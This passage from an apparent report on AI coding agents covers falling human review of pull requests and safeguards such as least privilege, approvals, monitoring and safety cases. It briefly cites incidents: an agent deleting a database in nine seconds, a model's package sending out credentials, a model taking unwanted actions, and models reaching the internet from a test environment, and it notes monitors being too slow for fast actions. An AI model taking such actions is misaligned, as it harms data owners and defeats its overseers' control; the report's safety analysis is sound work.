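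The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because total volume also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew much faster than these percentages suggest:

| For every 100 earlier pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
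|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

These are rough figures, calculated from the study's percentages. People commented on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many went through without human review.

Yet the usual warning signs barely changed. He and colleagues call the merge rate, the share of pull requests accepted into the product, essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the extra code had been full of obvious faults, at least one of these measures should have got worse.

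This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that quality stayed the same. A merge rate means less once the reviewers are mostly software. Someone has to notice a fault before undoing a change, and that may happen less often if fewer people read the code. The data also leave out service failures, security flaws and how hard the code will be to change in three years. If there are three times as many changes, there will be more faults even at a steady fault rate.

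Other projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat its code.

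Some of the decline in review may be sensible. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Among projects that skipped reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests people saved their attention for riskier code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code, so reviewers there were not simply approving it. He et al. found no such increase.

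Automated review doesn't approve everything either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that pull requests written by bots were about 21% less likely to be merged at any given time if GitHub's Copilot had reviewed them. But maintainers may have used Copilot more on doubtful changes, so this doesn't show that its reviews caught the bad ones.

Readable code helps most when someone has a reason to read a particular piece of it, such as after an incident or before a small script touches important data. It offers much less protection when a company relies on people to notice one bad line among thousands of routine changes.

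### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest protection is often to give an agent less access. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its task requires, so the charity's script could merge records but not delete the database. Someone has to work out those permissions for every task and update them when the task changes. Agents also run into more obstacles under tighter limits, and the trouble at PocketOS began when an agent tried to fix one. The system that holds the data therefore has to enforce the limits, since an instruction in the prompt is not enough.

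A company can also require a person to approve actions with serious consequences, such as deleting data, publishing code or paying money. This works best when the requests are few and clearly described, such as a request to use the ready-made function for writing off a single invoice. If the agent asks 200 times a day, the person may approve without reading. Approvals without comment increased at He and colleagues' company, which is a warning sign, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

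Developers can digitally sign skills and pin agents to specific versions of them. A signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since, which would make it harder to imitate a known brand. Pinning keeps an agent on the copy that someone checked and lets the team go back to it after a bad update. But an honest author can sign a faulty skill, and an agent pinned to an old version doesn't get security fixes, so someone has to keep checking new versions.

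Releasing changes reversibly or in stages limits the damage when the other measures fail. The charity could keep the old records for 48 hours after a merge, or try the script on 20 donors before the other 20,000. This requires extra storage and slows the work, and some actions can't be undone. For example, the registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package, but the package had already run on 15 systems and sent out a security company's credentials.

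Monitoring has a similar limit. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which check a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It now requires these monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That would help against an intrusion that lasts for days, but it would be too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

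Developers have also suspended access to a model or stopped evaluations after incidents. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had suspended internal access to a long-running model after it took unwanted actions. OpenAI then restored limited access with a monitor that can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of its own incidents.

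In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company reports significant costs and delays to its research. A pause also delays some safety testing that needs the same systems, which may be why OpenAI moved safety work to its new, more secure environments first.

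In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A developer would have to explain why it believes an agent can't cause serious harm and supply evidence for each step of its argument, so outsiders could look for weak steps. Preparing and checking a safety case takes time and specialists, and a weak case could give false reassurance.

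The 2026 incidents happened in tests, which suggests that a useful safety case would have to be ready before testing begins, not just before release. Developers would also have to test the assumptions behind it. In April, Anthropic and its testing partner could have argued in good faith that their evaluation was safe because the models had no internet access, and a single attempt to open a website from inside the test environment could have shown that they were wrong.
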